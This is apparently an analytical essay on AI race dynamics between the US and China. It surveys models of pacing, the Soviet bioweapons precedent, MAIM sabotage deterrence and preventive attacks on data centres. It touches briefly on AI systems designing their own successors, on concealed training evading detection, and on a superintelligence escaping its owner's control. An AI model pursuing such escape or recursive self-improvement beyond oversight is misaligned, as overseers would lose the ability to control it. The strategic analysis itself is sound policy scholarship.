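4. Chinese developers would not slow down merely because American ones did.

Amodei concludes that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead. If they slow down more, he writes in a passage that Qian quotes, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

If the leading state slows down until its rival catches up, safety researchers gain at most as much time as the length of the lead, however the state spreads out the slowdown. Suppose American AI is six months ahead and slows to half its usual pace, while Chinese AI continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. By then American AI has made six months' progress instead of twelve, so safety researchers have gained six months. If American developers stop completely, the lead lasts only six months, and the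 gain is again six months.

A six-month lead is too short to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. He proposes to lengthen the lead with tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and better security at American companies. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that to go further he would seek agreements with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want a longer lead over China, to allow more time to manage risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

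Amodei published a second part on 30 November, when Anthropic had already put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called that delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He also wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with older models. Anthropic's delay hardly affects the national lead, since its American competitors have not stopped. Google, for example, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

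Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that the lead is too short but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any realistic lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei treats China's pace as fixed until there is an agreement, while Lifland hopes that an American pause would make an agreement easier to reach.

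### A follower that depends on the leader

Amodei's fourth premise concerns both what Beijing wants and what Chinese developers can do. Even if the developers try as hard as before, they may progress more slowly once there is less American work to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in another's slipstream. Besides distilling American models and adopting proven methods, Chinese developers can buy training data months later at a fraction of the original price.

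ChinaTalk estimates that China lags by about six or seven months, and would lag by 13 or 14 without distillation. The second figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. On past trends, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute calculates that distillation closes about half of that gap.

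If copying always recovers half of the gap that computing power alone would produce, an American pause reduces the American lead by much less than Amodei's arithmetic suggests. The table shows how much of a 6.5-month lead remains if Chinese developers keep expanding their computing power at the usual rate.

| Length of American pause | Lead left if China's speed does not change | Lead left if copying recovers half the gap |
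|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 13 months | China 6.5 months ahead | level |

In the last column, the Chinese developers lose some of the benefit of copying each month the leader pauses. The United States could then pause for 13 months before China caught up. The estimate of one half is uncertain because it relies on a few experiments with distillation. A leader that pauses is also easier to copy than one that keeps advancing, so the follower might recover more than half.

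The effect also depends on whether the leader slows development or only delays release. If American companies kept building models but released them six months later, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy for six months, and ChinaTalk expects the true lead would hold or even grow. But capabilities inside the companies would advance as fast as before, so this would not be what Amodei means by pacing.

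Limits on computing power would slow the companies less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a 16-fold advantage amounts to a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so giving up half of its computing power would set the United States back by about that much. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a smaller American advantage of nine to one and also concludes that the United States has room to slow down. He argues that computing power will matter more as AI takes over more of the research, since it will determine how many AI researchers each side can run. His argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips and the United States could not, or if export controls failed during the slowdown.

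### Whether any lead is large enough

Qian objects that Amodei's rule would never require the United States to start slowing down. The rule's supporters want the lead to be as large as possible before that happens, but they do not say how large is enough. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down.

She thinks the cause is psychological. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still believe that China is catching up or winning. They point to China's other supposed advantages, such as its engineers, its data or the worldwide use of its open models, so a measured lead never reassures them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, treated the short lead as a reason to hurry. He said the United States was six to nine months ahead, so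 "every month counts", but he could have made the same argument about a lead of fifteen months.

Qian argues that these advantages would do little for China during a slowdown. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1 per cent of the web, so developers in both countries train their models on much the same material. Developers also get a growing share of their progress from the later stages of training, which need specialised data that China's surveillance and social media do not supply. An American slowdown would also not relieve China's shortage of advanced chips and memory.

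Amodei assumes that China will keep developing AI and could use an American slowdown to get ahead. Qian claims that even if China keeps going, a shortage of chips would prevent it from turning a limited slowdown into an important lead. Her argument is strongest for a slowdown of a few months. It would be weaker for one of several years, because China might make or smuggle enough chips in that time to end the shortage.

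Wanting the largest possible lead can be rational, because on Amodei's premises each additional month of lead allows another month of safety work. But a government also needs a rule for when to slow down and use that time for safety work, and he does not give one. Anthropic's delay in November shows that at least one company was willing to slow down without waiting for a larger lead. The American government was unwilling to do so, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

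Building up the lead also carries a danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China spent more or took greater risks in response, part of the extra lead would disappear before the United States could use it for safety.

### Racing until level, then stopping

Amodei expects a rival that draws level to keep going and pull ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes conditions in which the rival would stop after drawing level. In its model, two AI companies each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible). They can change speed at any time and respond to each other, unlike the states in Roussel and colleagues' model, which choose only once between racing and pausing.

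AI poses no danger while the more capable company is at or below a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the companies can advance. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows the further above it the company gets. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Until then, a company with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate

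e^(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a company that advances by 0.1 while its rival stands still raises its own profits by 22 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 10 per cent. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 11 per cent more.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability affects the danger, and development costs nothing. The follower can race without adding to the risk until it draws level, so it has little reason to hold back. In what they call the pacing equilibrium, it always races until it has caught up. The leader decides whether to wait. If safety is not too far behind, the leader slows down or pauses, the follower draws level, and both then keep to the threshold. If the leader is already far above the threshold, waiting would take so long and be so dangerous that the leader prefers to race on.

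Two cutoffs determine whether pacing or racing can last. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the "effective" risk, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, rising risk. Pacing can be an equilibrium if

effective risk ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

and racing can be one if

effective risk ≤ (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff compares racing together with pacing together. When both companies race, they advance faster by 1 − g, but each one's progress hurts the other, so their profits grow faster by only α − β for each unit of capability. If their loss from the risk is smaller than this gain, pacing breaks down. The upper cutoff applies to a company whose rival will race whatever it does. By slowing down, the company gives up the full α for each unit of its own progress and gets nothing in return, so slowing is worthwhile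 only if the danger is greater.

In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective risk of 0.9 lies between them, so the companies may end up either racing or pacing. The leader starts at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of the follower. If it keeps to the threshold and the follower races, they draw level after 0.2 units of time. The table gives the value of the leader's future profits as a multiple of its current rate of profit. Fudenberg and Koh report the two lower figures, and the top figure follows from their formulas.

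| What the leader does | What happens afterwards | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slows until the follower is level | Both keep to the threshold | 0.370 |
| Slows until the follower is level | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Races at once | Both race | 0.3448 |

Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the follower will stop racing once it catches up, but a mistake if the follower will keep racing. The danger is the same in both cases, and the only difference is what the leader expects the follower to do, as in Roussel and colleagues' world of Trust.

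A larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait. With the same numbers, a leader that starts 0.3 ahead would do slightly better by racing forever than by waiting at the threshold, even if the follower would start pacing once it caught up, because the leader has more of a lead to give up and must wait longer for the benefits of joint pacing. Supporters of a longer American lead hope it would instead make the United States more willing to slow down. Amodei, however, wants the leader to slow down while it is ahead and keep part of its lead, rather than wait for China to catch up.

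Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Racing also becomes less dangerous, but that effect is smaller. In the model, the speed of safety research doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. Amodei's comparison with 2023 suggests that it does, because he thinks researchers can learn the important lessons only from capable models. If he is right, a complete pause might also slow safety research.

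### What the rivals cannot see

In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep new systems in-house. A rival sees a company's progress only after a fixed delay, and new systems do not affect profits or the risk of disaster until then. Each company promises to pace as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival pacing, and to race otherwise.

A company that breaks the promise can race unseen until the detection delay ends. If *g* is 0.5, it gains half a unit of capability on its rival for each unit of time it stays hidden. Its rival then starts racing too, but cannot close the gap. Pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough or the danger great enough. The table uses the paper's formulas and the growth and safety figures from the earlier example, and assumes that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

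| Risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

The units do not correspond to months, so the table cannot show whether the delays at real companies are too long. It does show that secrecy quickly reduces the scope for cooperation. At a risk of 0.6, even a short delay makes cheating worthwhile.

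Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Amodei's first step is to give evaluators this access, and Anthropic has committed to it. But an American evaluator in an American company would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted the evaluator. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so China may need reassurance more than the United States does. Holding American models back longer would leave China with less to copy, but would also make it harder for China to tell whether the United States had slowed down.

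The players in this model are companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition", but do not develop the idea. Pacing would be easier for governments, because a government would also count the harm a disaster did to its people and so have more reason than a company to avoid one. Intense rivalry also makes pacing possible at a much smaller risk, because two states that cancel each other's gains have little to lose by slowing down together. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, so that a rival's progress does almost as much harm as one's own does good, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The upper cutoff stays at 1.0, so mistrust can still keep them racing.

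The model fits governments least well if the leader can win permanently. The companies in the model can always resume after slowing down, and one that falls behind loses profits but not its independence. A state that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage would not let a rival catch up, and would not trust the rival to stop once it had.

### When waiting brings learning

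A leader that slows down hopes to learn how to use the technology more safely. Stafford and colleagues included this benefit in their model, where a moderately hostile trailing state holds off unless it catches up.

A hypothetical example shows why hostility matters. Suppose the leader would have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if it used the technology today, and the trailing state would have a 20 per cent chance. Each state's chance rises by ten percentage points for every year it waits. Both states value using the technology first and safely at 1, and a disaster at 0. A moderately hostile state values a rival's safe success at 0.5.

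The trailing state's expected payoff today is 0.2 if it goes first and 0.3 (half of 0.6) if it lets the leader go first, so it waits. After two years both options are worth 0.4, and from then on the trailing state would rather go first. The leader can therefore wait two years, which raises its own chance of avoiding disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

Now suppose the trailing state is so hostile that the leader's success is worth only 0.1 to it. Letting the leader go first today is then worth 0.06, so the trailing state prefers its own 20 per cent chance of success and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster to avoid losing. If the leader sees this coming, it has to act at once, which raises its own chance of causing a disaster to 40 per cent, from the 20 per cent that two years of learning would have allowed.

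How long the United States could safely slow down depends on how many months ahead of China it is and on how bad China thinks an American success would be. Talk of winning the AI race permanently would shorten that time if Beijing took it seriously.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme after 1969

Biological weapons provide the most discouraging precedent for a leader that stops first. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons and keep only defensive research. The American programme was probably the more advanced, because Soviet biology was still recovering after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. The United States destroyed its stockpile in the early 1970s. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

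The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme instead. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded its leaders that new genetic engineering techniques could produce better weapons. Around 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that developed weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

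Many people who worked on Soviet weapons thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the American programme had continued in secret. Moscow had no reliable way to find out. The convention provides for no inspections, which the Soviet Union had long resisted in arms control. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The defensive research that Nixon kept could also look much like weapons work to outsiders.

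Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American biological weapons programme. This may have contributed to the Soviet decision to expand, though it is unclear how much. In December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement, Alibek visited American sites with an official Soviet delegation and concluded that the United States had no such programme.

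Alibek's memoir is better evidence of what Soviet scientists believed than of why their leaders acted. He joined the programme in the mid-1970s, after it had begun to expand, and a government that wanted the weapons anyway had good reason to tell its scientists that the Americans had them. The programme dated from the 1920s, and genetic engineering would have made it more attractive even if the United States had carried on. The case shows that a rival may continue after the leader halts, but it does not show that the American halt made the Soviet Union speed up.

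The Soviet Union also risked little by cheating. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States was unlikely to rebuild its biological arsenal even if it caught the Soviets cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival keeps to a slower pace because it expects the other side to race if it doesn't. An American threat to race would be much more credible in AI, where American companies want to build better models anyway. But the United States could tolerate a secret Soviet lead in biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and it might have no such protection against a secret Chinese lead in AI.

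AI development is in some ways harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, since it needs large data centres and many advanced chips, but what happens inside a data centre is much harder to see. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Amodei models a limit on self-improving AI on the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited missiles that each side could count by satellite. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 likewise banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

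Chips could supply some of the missing evidence. In *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove to another country what the chip had been used for. Both countries would have to trust the design and the factories, so inspectors would closely examine random samples. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. A state could still train a model in secret if it had stockpiled enough chips without the processor.

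## Sabotage and preventive attack as an alternative to catching up

A trailing state that cannot match the leader, and does not trust it to stop, can try to hold it back. It might spy on the leader's developers, sabotage their work or bomb the data centres where they train their models. A state that expects the leader to dominate it may think it has little to lose by taking these risks, whereas a state that could accept second place would have little reason to take them.

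### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

A war destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually some bargain both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why states may fail to reach it. When power is shifting, the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to be generous later, so the other side may attack preventively while it still has a chance.

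Suppose two states share benefits worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years, and the winner of a war would take everything. The trailing state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 15 in the fighting, whoever won. By attacking now, the trailing state can expect to get 0.4 × 100 − 15, or 25. Next year the leader will have superintelligence, and the trailing state's chance of winning will fall to 5 per cent. It could then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so it will have to accept whatever the leader offers. Even if the leader hands over all of this year's 10 to keep the peace, the trailing state does better by attacking now.

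Both states would prefer a deal that gave the trailing state 10 this year and 16 next year, for a total of 26. The leader would end up with 74 instead of the 45 it can expect from a war. But nothing will force the leader to hand over the 16 next year.

In general, let N be this year's benefits and F the later ones, p the trailing state's chance of winning now and q its chance later, and c the cost of war. The trailing state attacks if

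p(N + F) − c > N + max(0, qF − c).

The right-hand side is the most that the leader can credibly offer. In the example, the trailing state attacks if q is below one-third. A smaller shift in power would not cause a war, because the leader could compensate the trailing state with concessions today. Higher losses from fighting would also prevent war. If the trailing state lost 35 instead of 15 by fighting, its net payoff from attacking would be only 5, and the leader could satisfy it out of this year's benefits however far the trailing state's power was about to fall.

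Sabotage can appeal to a trailing state because it may prevent a shift in power with far smaller losses than a war. But it usually only delays the leader, so the trailing state gains something lasting only if it uses the time to catch up or to get an agreement it can enforce.

### When the case for racing is also a case for attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) use this reasoning to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China also understands that losing would leave it at America's mercy, so it would have a strong reason to attack the American project. That reason would grow stronger as the project came closer to success.

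Katzke and Futerman conclude that two such governments face the same trust problem as in Roussel and colleagues' model, and that a race could also end in a war between great powers.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the two governments holding the same beliefs at the same time. If Washington expected a decisive advantage while Beijing expected AI to spread slowly, the United States could race without provoking an attack, at least until Beijing changed its mind. Even with a motive, China would need an attack that worked and did not start a war it would lose.

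### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their name for the arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The argument has four premises:

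1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them too, so its rivals' survival is at risk either way.
2. Rivals watch each other's AI projects closely enough to see the danger before the leader finishes.
3. They are able to disable a project that threatens them.
4. Every state knows this, expects its rivals to disable any bid for dominance, and therefore does not make one.

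Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already deter one another with the threat of sabotage. They expect a worried state to escalate in steps, from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres would be among the last steps, and they think these would probably be unnecessary.

They also want governments to make the stand-off safer by telling each other which acts would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The stand-off is meant to last until the two sides can verify an agreement, not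 for decades.

A state far behind in AI can still threaten sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that Russia may have more reason than China to try it, since Russia cannot otherwise compete.

### Whether the rival would see the danger

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts the second premise. A foreign intelligence service can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to observe. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 had surprised them. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may come too quickly for anyone to react, that research is spread over many companies and sites, and that a state that fears sabotage has good reason to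 hide its progress or lie about it.

An intelligence service could therefore miss a real threat or see one that isn't there. False alarms are likely to be common if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader is close to superintelligence. The rival's analysts raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it is, and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. When they do raise the alarm, the chance that the threat is real is

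0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32 per cent.

Even with analysts this good, two alarms in three would be false, so a government that attacked as soon as it received one would usually be attacking without cause. But if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker defence of the threat itself, because a false alarm does more harm when a state has an attack ready and has promised to use it.

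The second premise is more plausible for China watching the United States than for the United States watching China. AI Frontiers describes security at the leading American laboratories as shockingly lax, while the Chinese government has few limits on surveillance of companies at home. Delaney also expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects. He is less sure that it could predict the consequences, because many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These people could have accurate reports from inside an American company and still not believe that it was about to succeed.

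### Whether there is a clear point at which to act

The best candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems designing their successors without human help. This could quickly turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

But AI already does part of this work, and its share can rise gradually until people do little of it. Delaney compares this to cutting a salami one slice at a time. The leader can keep adding chips and automating research without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. David Abecassis raised the opposite problem, that a recursion might take only days or weeks and end before a rival could respond.

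Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if that time turned out to be shorter. They also argue that a threat doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold.

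Vague threats sometimes work, but the American example concerns a plainly hostile act. A power cut that kills thousands of people is an attack wherever the exact line is. AI companies, by contrast, train better models every few months, and most of the time this threatens nobody. A leader could cross an unstated line without knowing, and its rival's first act of sabotage would then look unprovoked. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that early acts of sabotage may have to communicate where the line is, so it is important that those acts do not start a war.

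### Whether an attack would stop the leader

A data centre large enough to train a leading model is hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A leader that spent money and time on protection would also lose some of its lead.

Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets on its territory, and that neither could hit all of the other's without using nuclear weapons. He first made this objection with two colleagues at RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

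A state that wanted only to delay its rival could do less. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it sets American AI back by at least six months, which is about the length of the American lead in 2026. A delay of that length could in principle let China catch up, though Chinese developers would probably slow down too because they would have less American work to copy.

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter the leader even if an attack would work. The leader loses its project if its rival destroys it, but it also gives up the project if it backs down. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and the attempt costs 20. If the rival would destroy the project with probability w, trying is worth

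(1 − w) × 100 − 20,

which is positive unless w is above 80 per cent. To deter such a leader, the rival needs either a nearly certain attack or a threat to do additional harm.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a leader determined to go on. It could steer the leader away from the most dangerous methods, such as a full recursion, and make it spend heavily on protection. A leader that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal more about its intentions to its rivals. This defence is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the original, because a threat that makes a bid for dominance more expensive may delay superintelligence by a year or two without preventing it.

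### Whether an attack would lead to war

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a major war directly against each other. Delaney considers fear of escalation one of the main reasons for China not to attack, particularly if the United States had publicly promised to retaliate. AI data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow research could look like the start of a larger attack.

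Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction helped to keep the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side stays ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. Arnold describes how this could lead to conflict even between two states that both want peace. If each expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first.

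Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works through prevention and does not need a threat of retaliation, so critics should not judge it by the standards of mutual assured destruction. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence.

The comparison with Iran is the weakest part of this reply. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Hidden sabotage carries less risk of escalation, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary technical failure learns nothing about its rival's red lines. A more obvious attack would communicate them better, but would also be more likely to provoke a response.

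The leader might still prefer to back down. Delaney thinks that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that a president could present a slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender. He adds that China would have to slow its development too. If it sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, Washington would see this as an attempt to take the lead and would probably escalate.

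### Whether a lead can be decisive against a nuclear power

MAIM's first premise, that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, is least certain when those rivals have nuclear weapons. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses whether AGI would change the nuclear balance.

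Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most kinds of conflict, for instance with far better drones or cyberweapons, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation. AI might help it find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build defences that stopped the few missiles that survived a first strike.

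To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to stop almost every warhead the trailing state could use against it. Suppose the trailing state has 300 warheads able to reach the leader. If a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, 15 are left, and if missile defences stop 80 per cent of those, three still get through. To expect fewer than one explosion, the leader would have to destroy about 99 per cent on the ground and stop more than two-thirds of the rest. It could not test the whole operation in advance, and a miscalculation could destroy its cities.

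Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a rival's whole nuclear arsenal at once. A government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and he expects that an attempt would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let the leader get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so while losing or risking almost nothing. A leader with only a decisive advantage might decide that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worth the loss of trade or a small risk to American cities.

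A trailing state has much less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons would still protect it. It might become poorer and weaker than its rival, but it would probably survive as an independent country. It can also buy more missiles, submarines and decoys, which is safer than attacking data centres but would not protect it from economic decline or from a superintelligence that escaped its owner's control.

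The incentive to sabotage or attack a rival's AI program is strongest for a nuclear power that believes its arsenal will soon stop working as a deterrent, because for now it can still deter retaliation. A leading state that boasts that it can find submarines or stop missiles could therefore do more to provoke an attack than one that leads only in chatbots.

### Who has attacked nuclear programmes

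States have attacked nuclear facilities several times since 1943.

| Date | Attacker | Target | War already under way? | Did the target state have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Norwegian commandos and American bombers | German-run heavy-water plant in Norway | yes | no |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | yes | no |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | no | no |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Bushehr reactor site, Iran | yes | no |
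| 1991 | United States and allies | Iraqi nuclear sites | yes | no |
| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor, Israel (missed) | yes | yes, undeclared |
| 2007 | Israel | reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | no | no |
| about 2009–10 | reportedly the United States and Israel, by computer | enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | no | no |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iranian enrichment sites | no, the attacks began it | no |

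In the peacetime attacks, nuclear powers were protecting their lead over states that had no nuclear weapons. The attacks by states that were behind, or feared they were, all happened during wars. In 1943 many Allied scientists believed that Germany might be ahead, and in 1991 American aircraft were already bombing Iraq when it fired missiles towards Dimona.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought each other before, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. Only some of this applies to China and the United States. Their foreign policies are far apart and their armies fought in Korea, but China would be attacking a democracy that already has nuclear weapons.

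Most of the precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues offer also concern leading states. One is the philosopher Bertrand Russell's support in the 1940s for using or threatening war against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Another is American planning in the early 1960s to cripple the Chinese nuclear programme. In both cases the state considering an attack was far ahead. American officials asked Moscow in 1963 whether it would cooperate against China, but got no encouragement. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the episode from government records, report that an official study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the risks of an attack. The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not do so.

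Before its first nuclear test in 1949, the Soviet Union trailed the United States but did not attack the American nuclear programme. It had no good way to reach targets in New Mexico or Tennessee, and its army in Europe gave it some protection in the meantime. A trailing state today could reach a rival's computers much more easily, so the Soviet example is a better guide to open attack than to hidden sabotage.

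An attack can also make the victim work harder on the programme that was attacked. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's destruction of the Iraqi reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Syria, however, is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. A state leading in AI would be more likely to respond as Iraq did, because it would keep its researchers, its methods and most of its money, and would have proof of its rival's hostility.

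### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also expect the leader to be more likely to attack. They found that the chance of war over AGI is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly has seen what AGI can do and can use it to make an attack easier, whereas a trailing state would have to act on a forecast, against a rival that might already be stronger.

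Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- how much those would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because it will attack or because it will make intolerable demands once it is stronger

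The odds of a preventive attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark therefore concludes that convincing governments that AI is extremely powerful may help them prepare for it, but may also lead them to attack.

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the steps may not be independent, because China would be less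 willing to attack if it expected the Americans to fight back.

These writers disagree partly because they ask about different events. Hendrycks and colleagues count hidden sabotage, Delaney counts anything that sets the leader back six months, and Burdette and Demelash ask about war. Sabotage could be fairly likely even if war is very unlikely. Burdette and three colleagues at RAND list preventive war among six ways that AI could cause a conflict, though they say in the article's title that it probably won't.

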